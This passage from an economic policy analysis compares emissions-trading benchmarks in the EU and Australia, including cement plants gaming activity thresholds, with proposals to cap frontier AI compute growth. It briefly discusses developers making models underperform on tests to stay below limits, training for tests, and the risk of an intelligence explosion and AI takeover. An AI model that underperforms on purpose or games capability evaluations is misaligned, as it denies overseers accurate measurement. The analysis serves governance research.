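| 2023–24 | 90 / 10 | 0.951 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 2024–25 | 80 / 20 | 0.902 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
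| 2025–26 | 70 / 30 | 0.853 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 2026–27 | 60 / 40 | 0.804 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 2027–28 | 40 / 60 | 0.755 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 2028–29 | 20 / 80 | 0.706 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 2029–30 | 0 / 100 | 0.657 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

In the first year, the two facilities must cut by similar proportions, about 3% and 6%. By the last year, the clean one must be 18% below its starting intensity and the dirty one 45% below, or buy credits for the difference. The reward for early improvement therefore comes late, and owners who expect a future government to stop the transition halfway, as Alberta's did, will not count on it when planning new equipment.

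The slow start was a concession to get industry to accept the change. Facilities that compete with foreign producers can also apply for a slower decline in their baselines, as low as 1% a year for manufacturers. The Greens, whose votes the government needed, wanted a stricter scheme and obtained a limit on the total emissions of all covered facilities. Without that limit, total emissions could have risen with production, because the baselines follow output.

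In 2023–24, the first year under the new rules, covered emissions fell to about 136 million tonnes, roughly 2% below the year before. Facilities that beat their baselines earned about 8.3 million credits, each worth a tonne. This is a better result than in the previous seven years, but a few mines producing less could easily explain a 2% fall. It is also almost no evidence of how well industry averages work, because they had a weight of only 10% that year.

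A similar transition for compute would have to be much faster. At fivefold growth a year, the frontier would grow by a factor of 78,000 over the seven years of Australia's transition, and even a cap of 50% growth a year would let it grow 17-fold. The weights would also have a larger effect because developers' records differ so much. Giving the industry figure a weight of 10% barely changes the limit of an Australian facility that is 20% from the average. If a regulator gave A's 100-unit record a 10% weight in D's baseline, that baseline would rise from 10 units to 19 in the first year, before any permitted growth.

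## How EU emissions trading moved from past emissions to benchmarks

The European Union switched from past emissions to benchmarks in a single step at the start of 2013, while Australia is spreading the same change over seven years. Until then, governments gave each factory free allowances mostly according to its past emissions. Since then, free allowances for industry have followed common benchmarks, usually one for each product. Emissions data for every plant are public, so researchers have been able to see how companies responded.

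The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005 with power stations and heavy industry, and later added flights within Europe. Each year a company must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, or pay a €100 penalty for each tonne it can't cover. Companies can buy and sell allowances, so a spare one is worth money.

### National plans, 2005 to 2012

In the first two trading periods, 2005–2007 and 2008–2012, each government wrote a national plan that set the country's total allowances and divided them among named plants. EU law required governments to give away at least 95% of allowances in the first period and 90% in the second. Most governments based a plant's share on its emissions in a few earlier years. They had little reliable data for the first plans, so they relied on figures from companies, which received more allowances if they reported higher emissions. Companies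 often supplied these figures in a hurry and without outside checks.

The first verified emissions data came out in the spring of 2006. Governments had issued about 2.1 billion allowances for 2005, but plants had emitted only about 2.0 billion tonnes, a surplus of roughly 4%. The allowance price had been close to €30 in April and fell by more than half within weeks. Companies couldn't save first-period allowances for the second period, so by the end of 2007 those allowances were selling for a few cents.

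Inflated records probably caused only part of the surplus. Some power stations had switched from coal to gas because of the carbon price, which was the scheme's purpose, and governments had overestimated economic growth. The surplus was mostly in industry, because governments had been stricter with power companies, which face little foreign competition.

The recession that began in 2008 created a much larger surplus, because factories cut production while their allowances, which were based on emissions in better years, stayed the same. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s Emissions Trading System* (2020) concluded that the use of historical emissions had given many companies too many allowances, particularly in light of the recession. Carbon Market Watch's *The EU Emission Trading System* (2020) estimates that companies made more than €25 billion by selling surplus allowances between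 2008 and 2015. That figure comes from a campaign group and includes three years after the benchmarks came in, so it can't all be attributed to the old method.

Power companies also profited, but by charging customers for allowances they had received free. Suppose a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and an allowance for one tonne costs €20. Each megawatt-hour uses up allowances that the company could have sold for €18, so even with free allowances it will generate only if the electricity price covers that €18. Customers pay the higher price and the company keeps the difference, known as a windfall profit. Early studies of the German and Dutch markets found that generators passed on 60–100% of the carbon cost. In 2008 the analysts Point Carbon, working for the environmental group WWF, forecast windfalls of €23–71 billion over the second period for power companies in five countries.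 The forecast assumed allowance prices of €21 to €32, but the recession pushed the average price well below that, so the actual windfalls were probably near the bottom of the range or lower.

These windfalls came from giving allowances away, not from how governments calculated each plant's share, so benchmarks wouldn't have prevented them. From 2013 the EU made most power companies buy their allowances at auction. Eight lower-income countries could still give their power sectors some free allowances to pay for modernisation. The European Court of Auditors found that most of this funding went into refurbishing coal plants, and that the carbon intensity of electricity fell much less in these eight countries than in the rest of the EU.

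A government that used more recent base years for its second plan also penalised plants that had cut their emissions, just as an updating baseline penalises a developer that trains less.

### The benchmark formula

In 2013 a single EU-wide formula replaced the national plans:

free allowances = benchmark × historical output × leakage factor × correction factor

Each of the 52 product benchmarks is the average emissions per tonne of product at the cleanest 10% of plants that make it. The first values used data from 2007 and 2008. Two fallback benchmarks, one based on heat use and the other on fuel use, cover processes that don't fit a product category.

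Historical output was the plant's median yearly production in 2005–2008 or in 2009–2010, whichever was higher. New plants used their capacity instead and drew on a separate reserve. The European Commission, the EU's executive, chose these years in April 2011, after they had ended. Taking the higher median protected companies from the effects of the recession, but a plant whose market never recovered kept receiving allowances for goods it no longer made.

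The leakage factor is meant to prevent carbon leakage, where companies move production to countries with weaker climate rules. It was 1 for products listed as at risk. For other products, it fell from 0.8 in 2013 to 0.3 in 2020.

The correction factor reduces every plant's allowances by the same percentage if the total would exceed the share that EU law sets aside for free allocation. *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* (López Hernández, 2026) reports that plants kept 94.27% of their allowances after this reduction in 2013 and 78.01% by 2020. The factor also limits what companies can gain together by inflating their records. If every plant had overstated its output by 10%, the factor would have fallen to offset it, so a plant could have gained only by exaggerating more than average.

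Cement is a good example because its main ingredient, clinker, is much the same everywhere and causes most of cement's emissions. The first benchmark for ordinary grey clinker was 0.766 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. A plant with a historical output of one million tonnes would therefore have received, in 2013,

0.766 × 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.9427 = about 722,000 allowances

The table applies this to three invented plants that each still make a million tonnes a year. For comparison, the last column shows what each plant would get if the same total number of allowances were shared out in proportion to past emissions.

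| Emissions per tonne of clinker | Yearly emissions (tonnes) | Allowances to buy, benchmark | Allowances to buy, grandfathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.766 | 766,000 | 44,000 | 93,000 |
| 0.80 | 800,000 | 78,000 | 97,000 |
| 0.90 | 900,000 | 178,000 | 109,000 |

The dirtiest plant has to buy only slightly more allowances than the cleanest under grandfathering, but four times as many under the benchmark.

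If the dirtiest plant had wasted fuel in the base years and emitted 10% more while making the same amount of clinker, it would have received about 79,000 extra allowances a year under grandfathering, assuming an industry with many plants, and none under the benchmark. But if it had made 10% more clinker in those years, the benchmark would have given it about 72,000 extra. So a benchmark stops a firm from gaining by its own high emissions, but the firm still has a motive to inflate its output. It also has a motive to push for a higher benchmark, which would bring it more allowances per tonne it makes.

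### Cement plants and the activity thresholds

Because the formula used historical output, a plant could cut production and keep all its allowances. To limit this, the EU added three thresholds. If a plant's output fell below half its historical level, it got half its allowances the following year. If output fell below a quarter, it got 25% of its allowances, and below a tenth it got none.

Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, give the example of a clinker plant with a historical output of one million tonnes that is on course to produce 400,000 tonnes in 2012. Making another 100,000 tonnes would bring it to the threshold of 50% of historical output and double its free allowances for 2013. At €8 each, the extra allowances are worth €2.9 million. The extra clinker emits 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which costs €0.64 million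 to cover. That leaves €2.26 million, so the plant profits from the extra production as long as it loses less than about €22 a tonne on the extra clinker.

To find out whether plants did this, Branger and colleagues studied 246 of them. Companies don't publish each plant's output, so the researchers inferred it from emissions, which the EU publishes and which are closely linked to clinker output. They then estimated what each plant would have produced in 2012 without the thresholds, using its earlier output, its size and location, and national figures for cement consumption and economic growth. They ran 10,000 simulations to gauge the uncertainty.

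They also divided the countries into two groups. In Spain, Greece, Italy and other countries where the construction industry had collapsed, cement consumption was below 70% of its 2007 level. These countries had 117 of the plants, many of them close to a threshold. In countries such as Germany and France, most plants were well above the 50% threshold, so they had no reason to change anything.

In the countries with low demand, an unusual number of plants finished 2012 just above the 25% and 50% thresholds. The model predicted that 50 plants there would lose some of their allowances, but only 20 did. Clinker output in these countries was 7.2 million tonnes, or 15%, higher than the model predicted. It was 28% higher in Spain and 56% higher in Greece. Output in the other countries did not clearly differ from the prediction. Across the EU, the excess was 6.4 million tonnes, with a 95% interval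 of 2.3 to 10.2 million. It added about 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 5% of the sector's emissions.

Some companies moved production between plants. One Spanish company raised its weakest plant from 42% of historical emissions to 50%, while its two stronger plants fell from 57% and 68% to 46% and 56%. That put all three above the output threshold, which for clinker corresponds to about 45% of historical emissions. Other companies exported the surplus, mostly to Africa and Latin America. Net clinker exports from the low-demand countries rose from 1.9 million to 6.2 million tonnes in a year. Companies also seem to have put more clinker into their cement in place of cheaper substitutes, so emissions per tonne of cement went up.

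The table shows how many free allowances the cement sector would have received for 2013 under different rules.

| Rule | Countries with low demand (millions) | All countries (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Historical output, no thresholds | 74.5 | 144.5 |
| Thresholds, if plants had not responded | 55.1 | 123.2 |
| Thresholds, as plants did respond | 68.4 | 138.1 |
| Allowances follow actual output | 36.1 | 98.2 |

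The thresholds should have removed about 21 million surplus allowances but removed only 6 million. After covering their additional emissions, companies kept about 9 million allowances that they would otherwise have lost, worth roughly €71 million at the time. That sum is an upper limit on their profit because it leaves out the cost of transporting the clinker and selling it at a discount.

The totals depend on the model's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and they come from one industry in one very bad year. They also assume that the price and consumption of cement would have been the same under every rule, which may not hold at a higher carbon price. The evidence that companies gamed the thresholds is stronger. Plants clustered just above 50% in exactly the countries where the threshold mattered, which is hard to explain otherwise, and cement executives confirmed the practice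 in interviews.

Branger and colleagues prefer output-based allocation for cement, in which allowances rise and fall in proportion to production. In their example, each additional tonne of clinker below the threshold brought the plant 2.8 more allowances than it needed to cover its emissions. Without a threshold, each additional tonne would bring 0.72 allowances and use up 0.8, so the plant would gain nothing from making clinker that nobody wanted.

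Output-based allocation has drawbacks, however. When a cement company gets almost enough allowances to cover the emissions from each tonne it makes, the carbon price barely affects the price of cement, so builders have little reason to use less of it. The total allocation also grows with production, as with Australia's baselines.

A benchmark's effect also depends on which product it covers. A benchmark for clinker gives companies no reward for using less clinker in their cement. A benchmark for cement would reward that, but a company could then buy its clinker from someone else and keep the allowances. California uses a hybrid that counts both clinker and the minerals that replace it.

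### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors concluded that benchmarks had given companies significant incentives to improve energy efficiency, and that most people considered them better than using historical emissions. But it also found that the Commission had never measured how much efficiency had improved as a result, or collected the data needed to do so. Industrial emissions stayed roughly level between 2013 and the late 2010s. The auditors' favorable view therefore rests more on the reasoning behind benchmarks than on results.

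They also found some weaknesses. In some sectors, free allowances exceeded emissions because the data behind the first benchmarks were poor and allowances didn't follow production closely enough. A plant could also look cleaner than it was by replacing an on-site process with one that ran on bought electricity, whose emissions happened elsewhere. And the factor meant to direct help to industries vulnerable to leakage applied to nearly all industry, because the list of products at risk was so long. Even after the EU shortened the list for the period from 2021, it covered 94% of industrial emissions.

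### Benchmarks that tighten

The first benchmarks stayed the same for eight years. Since 2021 the EU has updated them every five years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* sets out the method for 2026–2030. The Commission compares the cleanest 10% of plants in 2021–2022 with the original value from 2007–2008, works out the average yearly reduction over those 14 years, and assumes the same rate continues until 2027–2028.

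For grey clinker, the average of the cleanest plants fell from 0.766 to 0.689. That is 10% in 14 years, or about 0.72% a year. Over 20 years it comes to 14.4%, so the new benchmark is

0.766 × (1 − 0.144) = 0.656

The yearly rate must be between 0.3% and 2.5%, however slow or fast the real improvement, which means a reduction of 6% to 50% over the 20 years. Both limits affect actual rates.

| Benchmark | Original value | Cleanest 10% in 2021–2022 | Reduction applied | Value for 2026–2030 |
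|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cement clinker (tonnes of CO₂ per tonne) | 0.766 | 0.689 | 14.4% | 0.656 |
| Hot metal, the iron used for steel (tonnes of CO₂ per tonne) | 1.328 | 1.360 | 6% (minimum) | 1.248 |
| Heat (tonnes of CO₂ per terajoule) | 62.3 | 7.2 | 50% (maximum) | 31.2 |

The cleanest producers of hot metal emitted slightly more per tonne than the original benchmark, but the benchmark fell anyway, so on average even they now have to buy allowances. For heat, the cleanest plants emit less than a quarter of the new benchmark and get far more free allowances than they need. Many of them probably burn wood or other biomass, which counts as zero emissions.

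The updates give companies a new reason to care what the cleanest plants report. Because the Commission extrapolates 14 years of change to 20, any change in the measured average moves the benchmark 1.43 times as much (20/14). If the cleanest clinker plants had reported an average of 0.699 instead of 0.689, the benchmark would have been about 0.670. A plant making a million tonnes a year would then have received about 14,000 more allowances a year for five years.

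No single company has much influence on that average in a sector with hundreds of plants, but some sectors are much smaller. According to López Hernández, only five hydrogen plants were efficient enough to receive all their allowances free in 2021–2025. A company that owned one of the cleanest hydrogen plants, along with several dirtier ones, might benefit from postponing an upgrade until after the years the Commission measures. An outsider would find it hard to tell that from an ordinary delay.

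The EU also replaced the three activity thresholds. It now compares a plant's average output over the last two years with its historical level, and adjusts its allowances if the difference is more than 15%. For example, a plant whose average falls by 20% loses 20% of its allowances. There is still a step at 15%, but it is much smaller than the old one at 50%.

Suppose a plant with a historical output of a million tonnes is heading for a two-year average of 800,000. Making another 100,000 tonnes in one year would raise the average to 850,000, just enough to avoid the adjustment. At the new clinker benchmark, the plant would keep about 131,000 allowances and use 80,000 of them to cover its additional emissions, for a gain of 51,000. In the earlier example, the same extra production gained the plant about 281,000. But allowances are far more expensive than in 2012. At €70 each, the smaller gain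 is worth €3.6 million, more than the €2.26 million that was enough to get cement companies to produce extra then.

The EU is phasing out free allowances for some products. Since January 2026 it has charged importers of cement, steel, aluminium, fertiliser and hydrogen a carbon price similar to the one its own producers pay. This reduces the need to protect domestic plants with free allowances, so the EU multiplies each plant's allocation for these products by a factor that falls from 97.5% in 2026 to zero in 2034. The table covers a clinker plant that makes a million tonnes every year, and assumes that the correction factor stays at 100%, as it was from 2021 to 2025.

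| Year | Benchmark | Correction or border factor | Free allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.766 | 94.27% | 722,000 |
| 2020 | 0.766 | 78.01% | 598,000 |
| 2021 | 0.693 | 100% | 693,000 |
| 2026 | 0.656 | 97.5% | 640,000 |
| 2028 | 0.656 | 90% | 590,000 |
| 2030 | 0.656 | 51.5% | 338,000 |

In 2021 the plant got more allowances than the year before, even though its benchmark had been cut by almost 10%, because the correction factor no longer applied. So for most of the period, the benchmark mainly determined how plants compared with one another, and the other factors had as much effect as it did on how many allowances each plant got.

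### The dispute over the 2026 values

The benchmark values for 2026–2030 were due in April 2026. On average, they would reduce free allocation by more than 16% compared with 2021, and the heat and fuel benchmarks would fall by 34% each. Companies began lobbying well before the Commission published a draft. In February, energy-intensive industries asked it to suspend further reductions. In April, another group of companies asked it to keep the heat and fuel benchmarks unchanged or cut them by only the minimum 0.3% a year. Italy, Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania wanted to freeze all the old values until the EU had reviewed the whole scheme.

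Some of the complaints had merit. Spain's industry minister pointed out that a single heat benchmark covers processes at very different temperatures, and suggested a separate reference level for each temperature range. A factory that needs very high temperatures may have no practical way to get its emissions as low as those of a factory that makes low-temperature steam from wood. But the companies that signed the letters wanted higher benchmarks for everyone, including plants that could have improved.

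For about 14 products, the Commission counted emissions from the electricity the cleanest plants bought as well as emissions from their own sites. This raised the average for those plants, and therefore the benchmarks and the free allowances based on them. Argus' *EU consults on ETS benchmark values for 2026-30* (2026) reported the Commission's estimate that this would cost about €4 billion over the five years. The Commission also said that free allowances would still cover about 75% of industry's emissions on average.

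Member states approved the values on 15 June, with 17 in favour, 5 against and 5 abstaining. Makuch (2026) reported in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* that the Commission had promised in return to review its method and give industry more free allowances. The regulation, published two weeks later, contains a promise to propose higher heat and fuel benchmarks.

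The proposal followed in July. According to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), it would keep the data and the general method but change the maximum yearly reduction for heat and fuel. The new maximum would be the rate that used up about 80 million spare allowances without triggering the correction factor. The Commission would therefore work backwards from the number of allowances available to the benchmark, which is far from basing the standard on what the cleanest plants have achieved.

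On 12 November, governments and the Parliament provisionally agreed on even more, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). Energy-intensive industries would get about 121 million additional allowances by 2030, worth some €8.5 billion at €70 each. Plants had forfeited about 28 million of these by failing to meet conditions such as making energy-efficiency improvements. Both institutions still had to endorse the deal.

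The companies got this by lobbying together, much as the airlines did over their common baseline, with support from governments that wanted to protect jobs. No company could have obtained it by changing its own records. On 17 July, less than three weeks after it published the values, the Commission also proposed letting companies keep free allowances for longer than planned if they have climate investment plans, according to *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026). A company deciding whether to rebuild a dirty plant now has to guess whether the next benchmark will be as strict as the published method implies.

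## Applying benchmarks to AI compute

The EU could set benchmarks for cement because a tonne of clinker is much the same whoever makes it. A benchmark for AI compute would also have to be multiplied by a measure of output, but AI developers make nothing as uniform. They sell answers, subscriptions and code, and they train some models that nobody outside the company uses.

A regulator can safely reward a cement plant for making more clinker per tonne of emissions, because people want the cement and the emissions are an unwanted side effect. In AI, customers pay for capability, which is also what the cap is meant to slow. Rewarding developers for getting more of it from each FLOP could therefore make capability grow faster.

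### What could count as output

Compute is the easiest output to measure, since the regulator has to count it anyway. But an allowance based on the compute a developer used last year is still a baseline drawn from the developer's own record and updated each year, so the developer can raise it by running computation it doesn't need. An allowance based on this year's compute would rise with the developer's use and so wouldn't limit it.

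Customer queries are at least separate from research. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that an average query takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters. If a regulator allowed 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP of research per query, a developer serving that model would get about 0.18 FLOP of research per FLOP of serving. A developer that answered with a small model using a hundredth of the compute would get 17.5. It could also raise its query count by giving the service away, or by adding a feature that queries the model whenever someone opens an app. Counting tokens instead of queries would encourage long-winded answers. Customers might like the free access, but the most popular developers would be allowed the most research.

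Revenue is harder to fake because auditors already check it. Still, a developer could inflate it by bundling AI with its other products and attributing most of the price to the AI, or two developers could buy services from each other. Tying allowances to revenue would also discourage price cuts. If a developer halves its price and sells 50% more, its revenue falls by a quarter, and so does its allowance. Revenue also measures commercial success, which has little to do with how carefully a company develops AI.

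Measured capability per FLOP is the closest match to an efficiency benchmark, but probably the worst choice for a growth cap. Capability has no natural unit, so a model that scores 160 on an index isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80. Developers could also train for the tests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game even pretraining loss, because it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so scores badly on ordinary text.

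Deliberate underperformance helps a developer that wants to look weak to stay below a limit, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch it, for example by training the model further on the tasks in the test. Under a capability benchmark, developers would want to look strong, and further training wouldn't reveal that a model had been trained specifically for the test. Keeping the tests private would help. But even a perfect measure of capability would give the most compute to the developer whose methods were improving fastest.

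### Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade proposal

Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce AI's energy use and help academics and small companies compete with the largest developers. They aren't trying to slow AI down. In their scheme, each company above a certain size receives free allowances every year:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP the company uses, and the benchmark is a standard amount of energy per FLOP. (The paper uses "watts", but the formula requires energy.) The assistance factor can be 1 for every company, or the regulator could raise it for a company that uses clean power and lower it for one that has broken the rules or abused a monopoly. Companies may sell spare allowances or save them for later years.

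The scheme covers only inference (running finished models) for customers. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a blanket cap on compute for AI development would be harsh and damage research. Covering only inference is reasonable given their aims, but it makes the scheme a poor fit for a growth cap. A company short of allowances could move chips from serving customers to training, which needs no allowances.

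The number of FLOP a company may use is its energy allowance divided by its own energy use per FLOP:

permitted FLOP = FLOP used × (benchmark / own energy per FLOP) × assistance factor

With an assistance factor of 1, a company as efficient as the benchmark is allowed as many FLOP as it uses, and one that needs 20% less energy per FLOP than the benchmark is allowed 25% more than it uses. So if output means this year's FLOP, the scheme doesn't cap total FLOP.

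Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and the total number of FLOP to fall with it. But a lower benchmark only reduces the energy allowed for each FLOP. If the benchmark falls by 20% while companies use 50% more FLOP, the total energy allowance rises by 20%. Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap-and-trade programmes, which fix a total, from credit programmes, which don't, and their own scheme looks more like a credit programme.

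The answer changes if output is an average of past years. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's two-year rolling average as an example. Suppose a company at the benchmark used 100 units of inference two years ago and 300 last year. Its allowance this year would be 200, so it would have to cut its use by a third or buy allowances. That would be a real cap, and very tight for a growing company. But Bornstein and Bedi rejected equal allowances for all companies partly because these would force large developers to cut back on users, so they probably do not want this version.

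Their mathematical result doesn't settle the matter. They assume that a company's loss, meaning its models' errors, falls as it uses more FLOP, and that each FLOP has a constant cost. If x is the number of FLOP, a the cost of each and k a positive constant, the company maximises

−x⁻ᵏ − ax

and so chooses x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1)). With trading at a price of b per FLOP, it chooses x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller. The proof is correct, but it treats both the price and the company's allowance as given. The allowance doesn't appear in the answer, which would be the same for a flat tax of b per FLOP.

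In the scheme itself, the allowance depends on x. If a company gets s FLOP of allowance for each FLOP it uses, the same steps give

x = (k / (a + b(1 − s)))^(1/(k+1))

The table shows what this does when k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01.

| Allowance | FLOP the company chooses to use |
|---|---|
| No scheme | 10 |
| Fixed in advance | 7.1 |
| 0.8 per FLOP used (less efficient than the benchmark) | 9.1 |
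| 1 per FLOP used (at the benchmark) | 10 |
| 1.25 per FLOP used (more efficient than the benchmark) | 11.5 |

A company at the benchmark uses as much compute as it would without the scheme, and an efficient one uses more. The price b also wouldn't stay at 0.01 if most companies had all the allowances they needed. A regulator could fix this by scaling down every assistance factor until the allowances added up to a chosen total, much as the EU does with its correction factor. Bornstein and Bedi don't propose that, and it would give companies a strong motive to lobby over their own factors.

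### Larsen and Dean's 15% cap

Larsen and Dean's proposal of November 2026 restricts research instead of inference. A company may use no more than 15% of its compute for capabilities research and development, which includes training more capable models. They don't call this a benchmark, but it works like one. If capabilities research may take 15% of the total, the other 85% determines how much research the company may do:

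permitted capabilities research = other compute × (0.15 / 0.85)

A developer may therefore use about 17.6 hours of compute on capabilities research for every 100 hours it uses on other work. The unit of output is an hour of other compute and the benchmark is 0.176, so the allowance rises and falls with current output. For the same 100 hours, a 20% cap would permit 25 hours of capabilities research and a 5% cap about 5.3.

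This favours companies with many customers. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2. A developer whose customers pay for the other 85% of its chips can do an hour of capabilities research for $2. A developer with no customers has to pay for 6.7 chip-hours for each one it uses for capabilities research, which brings the cost to $13.33. It could fill the other hours with safety research, which may be worth doing but brings in no money. A company that hasn't launched a product would be in the worst position, even if it had plenty of chips.

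The scope of "other compute" could matter more than the percentage. If the rule counted the chips that a company such as Google uses for search and advertising, it would permit far more AI research there than at a company that only sells AI. Larsen and Dean's example disclosure includes idle compute in the total. If idle compute were also included when calculating the 15% limit, a company could get more research time by leaving extra chips switched off.

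A company could also serve customers wastefully. If it finds a way to answer the same queries with 100 fewer chip-hours, it loses 17.6 chip-hours of permitted research unless it finds another use for the chips. Cement benchmarks, by contrast, gave plants a reason to waste less. The incentive to waste compute is probably weak for a company with more customers than it can serve, because it can sell the saved hours.

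A more serious problem is that serving customers can help research. A developer could sell model access to another firm, which would use it to generate training data, filter the data and sell it back. Larsen and Dean count serving as capabilities work when it feeds back into training. In August the AI Futures Project suggested going further, with companies agreeing not to buy any AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. Genuine safety research can also advance capabilities. The August estimates assumed that using 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% directly for capabilities. At that rate, a 15% cap could in effect be a 20% cap.

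Larsen and Dean's formula also gives a company the same research allowance for an hour of safety work as for an hour of serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that the split between the two could matter a great deal. In Gan's economic model, a company can take compute for extra safety research from customers, which doesn't delay new capabilities, or from capabilities research. In the main case, taking it from customers early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. Those numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, but they are a reason to set a minimum for safety as well as a maximum for capabilities, as the August proposal did.

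### How much delay the cap would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a very rapid rise in capability once AI systems do most AI research. They aren't very confident in the details of their proposal. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they think governments should use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

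The cap's start date matters because AI progress may be fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably match a team of the best human researchers in 2027. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. If the forecast is right, a cap that starts in 2028 may miss the period when it would help most.

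A simple calculation suggests that a delay of about a year is plausible. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, including customer use that feeds into training, so a 15% cap would cut that by a factor of 4.4. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If the company had 4.4 times less compute and the same labour, a year's software progress would take about two years. The delay could be shorter because the company's total compute keeps growing, or longer because slower progress also delays the AI systems that would speed up research.

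However, the cut happens only once. If the company's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with global AI capacity, it would be doing as much capabilities research as before after about 15 months. A regulator that wanted a lasting limit on growth would have to keep lowering the percentage or also cap the total. Calero's hard limit on R&D compute would cap the total.

Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare the cap with restrictions on the AI models that companies may use for their own research. Under a lag, a company may use only models that are at least a set number of months old, or models no more capable than those it had that many months ago. Under a freeze, it may not use models above a fixed capability level. Lifland and Dean think the compute cap is about as good as these restrictions or slightly better, but could easily change their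 minds. Ideally, they would combine the cap with a lag or freeze, because the cap slows research immediately and the other two have more effect in the long run. If one approach is much easier to pass, they would support that one.

Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting periods would delay AI milestones by much less than a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the milestones don't exactly match Larsen and Dean's. A longer lag would cause more delay, and in August the AI Futures Project suggested nine months.

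A lag also has a baseline, but setting it doesn't require measuring output. Each developer is limited to its own models from some months ago, so A could still use better models for research than D if A's old models are better than D's new ones. A freeze sets the same capability ceiling for everyone. Under either rule, having more customers doesn't give a company more research time.

### The subsidy to output

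Economists have studied this kind of allocation for decades. When a firm's allowance grows with its output, each extra unit it makes brings in allowances that it can use or sell, so the scheme taxes emissions and subsidises output at the same time. Fischer (2001), in *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, shows how this affects prices. In a competitive market,

product price = production cost + allowance price × (emissions per unit − free allowances per unit)

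If a firm gets as many allowances per unit as it needs, the last term is zero and customers pay only the production cost, much as in the cement example. Fischer also distinguishes two versions of the policy. If the regulator fixes only the average emissions per unit, total emissions rise with output. If it fixes total emissions and divides that total by output, the allowance price has to rise, because firms must cut emissions per unit further to replace the reductions that would otherwise have come from lower sales.

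Sterner and Muller (2008), in *Output and abatement effects of allocation readjustment in permit trade*, reach the same conclusion about schemes without a fixed total, and show that basing allowances on last year's output also subsidises production. Basing them on last year's emissions is worse in one respect, because it gives firms less reason to cut emissions per unit of output, and possibly none if they expect the allowance price to rise fast enough. They don't analyse allowances based on current emissions, saying that this "clearly does not make sense". Bornstein and Bedi's formula has the same flaw if the regulator wants to reduce computation, because FLOP is then both the output and the equivalent of emissions.

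The subsidy is sometimes justified. Income and other taxes already discourage production, and Fischer and Fox (2007) find in *Output-Based Allocation of Emissions Permits for Mitigating Tax and Trade Interactions* that the subsidy can offset some of that harm, while grandfathering doesn't. Sterner and Muller also accept that it may be justified when a regulator wants to change how firms produce without reducing how much they produce. That fits Larsen and Dean's cap quite well, since they want less capabilities research but not fewer customers. But customers also bring in money for more chips, which permit more research.

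There is even a case for dividing a fixed total according to past use instead of output. Böhringer and Lange (2005), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, study firms that know their present choices will affect their later allowances. They find that in a closed trading system, where the firms' own demand sets the allowance price, the best rule gives each firm allowances in proportion to its earlier emissions, plus an amount it can't influence, and ignores past output. Every firm then has the same motive to inflate its emissions, and the allowance price can rise to offset that motive.

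A compute market limited to a few developers would be closed in this sense. But the offset works only if the total covers the years when firms build up their records, so the offset wouldn't stop developers from enlarging their runs before the rule began. With only a few developers, a large one could also influence the allowance price, which makes the result less reliable for AI.

### Dividing a fixed total by output

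Suppose the regulator fixes the combined size of the four developers' largest runs at 300 units, the same total as under own-run baselines with 50% growth. It then divides the 300 units among the developers in proportion to their shares of some measure of output, such as customer use.

| Developer | Largest run so far | Share of output | Allowance by output | Own-run allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
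| A | 100 | 40% | 120 | 150 |
| B | 60 | 40% | 120 | 90 |
| C | 30 | 15% | 45 | 45 |
| D | 10 | 5% | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 100% | 300 | 300 |

The only change is that 30 units move from A to B. B has as many customers as A but has trained smaller models, so it may double its largest run, while A may enlarge its own by only 20%. If the developers can't trade, the largest run in the industry is 120 units instead of 150, even though the total is the same. C and D gain nothing, because their shares of output match their shares of past compute. Allocating compute by output helps a follower only if it is already closer to the leader in customers than in compute.

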